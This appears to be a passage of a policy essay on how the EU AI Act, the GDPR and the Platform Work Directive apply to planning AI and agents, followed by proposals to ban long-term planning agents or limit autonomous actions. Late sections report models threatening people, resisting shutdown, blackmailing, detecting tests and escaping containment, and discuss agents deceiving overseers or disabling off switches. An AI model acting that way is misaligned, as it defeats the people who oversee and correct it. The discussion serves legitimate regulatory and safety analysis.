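The duties are binding but don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500's *The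 EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so they won't move if the other standards are late too.

According to the same article, a high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties take effect for its type is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A dispatch planner installed in 2027 might therefore be exempt for years, even if its delivery targets tighten every month, because updating its estimates with new data arguably does not change its design.

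### What Articles 9 and 14 require

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the system against metrics chosen in advance. For a planner, risk management should include asking what the objective leaves out. For example, an assessor could follow a delivery van for a morning and notice that its route passes a school the objective doesn't account for.

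Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so an agent that works alone for hours should need more oversight than a dispatch tool that proposes one order at a time. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

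This answers part of Green's criticism, because the Act requires oversight to be effective and places duties on the company as well as the reviewer. But making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest remedy, since the radiologists presumably knew that an AI can be wrong. The Act also doesn't require the provider to publish how many errors its reviewers catch, though the standard for human oversight could still include a test of this.

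### Four planners under the Act

| Planner | Class under the AI Act | Do Articles 9 and 14 apply? | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-game program | minimal risk, or outside the definition | no | tell players they are dealing with an AI, if it chats with them |
| War simulation sold as a game | minimal risk | no | the same |
| War simulation used only for military purposes or scientific research | outside the Act | no | none under the Act |
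| Rider dispatch by location and availability only | generally not high-risk | no | platform-work and data-protection law |
| Rider dispatch that uses ratings or acceptance rates | high-risk, Annex III point 4 | from 2 December 2027 | tell riders about the system, and platform-work and data-protection law |
| Traffic software that changes the lights, run by a critical operator | high-risk, Annex III point 2 | from 2 December 2027 | keep records of its operation |
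| Traffic software that only analyses the flow | not high-risk | no | none specific |

The board game, the war simulation and the traffic lights might all run on the same search algorithm. The Act treats them differently because of what depends on the result. That seems right for the game, but less so for the war simulation. A system that recommends targets to officers could do far more harm than a dispatch planner, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes because the EU leaves military matters to its member states.

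A game can still break the Act's bans, which apply to every AI system. Article 5 prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A planner that learned to keep problem gamblers buying loot boxes might break this rule, but someone would first have to prove the harm, and the article doesn't list addiction as a vulnerability.

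Whether a rider-dispatch system is high-risk depends on what information about riders the planner uses. The Commission considers a system high-risk if it withholds delivery slots from riders who accept fewer orders or respond more slowly, because it then allocates work according to personal behaviour. A system that assigns the nearest free rider is generally not high-risk. Meituan's planner uses an estimate of how likely a rider is to be late. If that estimate depends on the rider's own record, a system with the same design would be high-risk on a European platform.

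This line matches the risk of unfair treatment more closely than the risk of injury. A dispatch planner might give every rider the same impossible deadline and send them all the wrong way down the same street. If it has no information about individual riders and nobody uses its records to rate them, it would probably not be high-risk under point 4. Once the platform lowers late riders' scores, the system evaluates their performance and is covered.

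Point 2 covers only safety components, and the Commission's draft excludes software that merely optimises an infrastructure's performance. The draft still classes software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, because a failure could cause collisions or block ambulances. Software that analyses the same traffic without directly triggering any change is not high-risk. A traffic-light planner may therefore drop out of the high-risk class if an operator has to press a button to adopt its timings, even though the evidence on automation bias suggests that the operator will usually press it. The Commission takes the opposite view in the employment rules, where it treats a decision as the system's own if the person who formally makes it relies heavily on the output.

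A member state must also have officially identified the operator as critical. The high-risk duties might therefore not apply to the same traffic-light planner in a small town.

### What the guidelines add about agents

The Act has no separate risk class for agents. The Commission's draft covers them mainly to prevent companies from splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Under the draft, systems that work together towards a high-risk use are assessed as one, including agentic systems that interact "through linked actions". For example, one agent might collect riders' delivery times, another summarise them, and a third decide who gets the evening shift. The first two do only minor work, but none of the three could claim an exemption.

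General-purpose assistants raise a different problem, since nobody knows in advance what users will ask for. According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A business that turns such an assistant into a tool for managing staff can take on the provider's duties.

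Read literally, this would make many of today's language-model agents high-risk, since companies advertise them for all kinds of office work. Providers can respond by clearly excluding high-risk uses, but customers may ignore the exclusion. Responsibility would then shift to customers, who know much less about how the agent plans.

These rules would barely have applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its own models and a hacking test is not an Annex III use. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society at large and to report serious incidents. These duties depend on a model's capabilities, not its use. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

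### Decisions about workers

Two other EU laws protect the people whose work a planner organises, whatever technique the planner uses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let people get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

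Courts have read the word "solely" strictly, which makes this right harder to avoid. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, finding that human involvement in the closures was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a rider's score might count as an automated decision if the platform relies heavily on it to assign work.

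Article 22 works best for a single serious decision, such as closing an account. It fits planning less well, because a planner makes thousands of small choices, few of which significantly affect a rider on their own. A rider who gets slightly worse orders all year may lose as much as one whom the platform suspends for a month, but has no single decision to contest.

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to automated systems that take or support decisions about work assignments, earnings or safety, so it can cover a dispatch planner whether or not the planner counts as AI. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) describes its main points. Platforms must explain how their systems monitor and evaluate people, and consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes. They may not monitor private conversations or track people who are off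 duty. A human must decide whether to dismiss someone.

Platforms must also review the effects of their systems' decisions at least every two years and give reviewers the authority to override those decisions. A person who challenges a decision must get a written answer within two weeks. For workers whom the law treats as employees, platforms must assess the risk of accidents and may not use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on them. These rules come closer than any others in these laws to addressing the shrinking delivery window. They cover only employees, which is a weakness, but the directive also makes it easier to qualify as one by presuming employment where a platform directs and controls the work.

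Delivery riders have accidents often enough for this to matter. Human Rights Watch cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden that found riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, 2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to the Hungarian news site 444 (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét szolgáló uniós előírásoknak*, 2026). In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law. The Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. Until a country writes the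 directive into its own law, its riders generally can't rely on it directly in a lawsuit against a private platform.

### The proposal to bar long-term planning agents

All these laws assume that a provider can find out how its system behaves before people depend on it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*) that this assumption won't hold for some planners. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook chapter on agent designs.

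Cohen and colleagues study long-term planning agents, which choose whichever plan they expect to serve their goal best over a long period. If such an agent plans much better than people, its best plan may include deceiving them or preventing them from interfering. Cohen and colleagues see no good way to test for this, because a capable agent in a sealed environment might recognise the test and behave well until its release, while testing it in the real world could itself cause the harm.

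"Regulating advanced artificial agents" (2024) concludes that regulators should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Because nobody can safely measure these agents' dangerous abilities, the ban would cover any agent trained with enough resources that it might have them. Governments would also have to monitor those resources, such as computing power and large existing models.

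Some evidence from the last two years supports the argument about tests. Claude Opus 4 made threats far more often when it concluded that its situation was real, and later models often say that they seem to be in a test. OpenAI's agents also escaped an environment meant to contain them.

Other evidence suggests that tests are still useful. Researchers have observed models resisting shutdown and blackmailing people in artificial settings. Such results are good evidence of danger, so tests could justify barring a particular agent even if passing them is poor evidence of safety. Methods for examining a network's internals may also become harder to fool, though so far they have revealed plans of only a few steps.

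Deciding which agents the ban covers would also be difficult. AlphaZero plans better than any human over a whole game of chess and threatens nobody, so the rule would have to consider what an agent can do as well as how well it plans. A developer could train a model only on short tasks and then run it in a loop for weeks, and it would be hard to prove that the result was a long-term planner. METR's time horizons wouldn't prove it either, because they measure how difficult a task is rather than how far ahead an agent plans.

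Philosophers such as Gallow and Thorstad dispute the premise that capable planners would tend to seek control. Supporters of a ban can reply that it may be reasonable even if the danger is unlikely, because these agents could still be built later, while a loss of control might be permanent. That reply is strongest for agents far more capable than people, and weak for a planner that schedules deliveries a month ahead.

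### Limiting how long an agent may act alone

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, shares the concern of Cohen and colleagues but objects to using training resources to decide which systems to regulate. Training resources are a fair guide for ordinary language models. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word pieces in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion words or word pieces, this gives about 4 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the EU's threshold.

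Agents can also gain ability after training by searching longer before they act. KataGo can search 4,096 positions per move or ten million with the same training. Osogami considers regulating this later computation too, but finds it hard to define because agents may store and reuse results, several may work on the same problem, and some keep learning while they work.

He proposes regulating the number of actions an agent takes on its own. He argues that developers can identify and remove actions that are harmful by themselves, and that short combinations are not much riskier. But nobody can be sure the same holds for thousands or millions of actions that an agent has chosen to work well together. In its simplest form, the rule lets agents take T actions in a row if experience has shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. A regulator would need to observe only the actions,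 whereas a side-effect penalty requires a description of the world's state.

The agent that could disable its off switch gains nothing from doing so over 15 steps or fewer, so it would build up a perfect record with no warning of what it would do over 16. The gradual rule would expose the behaviour at 16 steps, while a company that went straight from 10 steps to 100 would discover it only when the agent had much more to gain.

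To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Repeating this for each added step, up to 1,000 steps, would take 30 million runs. Osogami suggests also accepting sequences that are similar enough to ones known to be safe. This would reduce the work, but someone would have to define "similar enough".

Steps are hard to count because a single action can be very small or very large. A driverless car that decides ten times a second takes 36,000 actions an hour, while an agent that writes and starts a program may take only two, even if the program runs for a week. A limit of 100 actions per agent would also have had little effect in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents shared one message board and could continue each other's work. Regulators would have to count the agents' actions together. Osogami cites cooperation between agents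 as an argument against limits on computation, but it is equally a problem for his own rule.

The premise that single actions are harmless is also false for many machines. The Cruise car dragged the woman under it after one wrong decision, so a limit on consecutive actions would not have helped her. The proposal suits software agents better, since they usually do harm through many small steps.

When the agent reaches the limit, somebody has to decide whether it may continue. If that person clicks "continue" out of habit, the rule only adds a pause. A check after every 500 actions could work better than one before every action, because the reviewer would have fewer decisions and more time for each. Nobody seems to have tested how often such reviewers notice that something has gone wrong.
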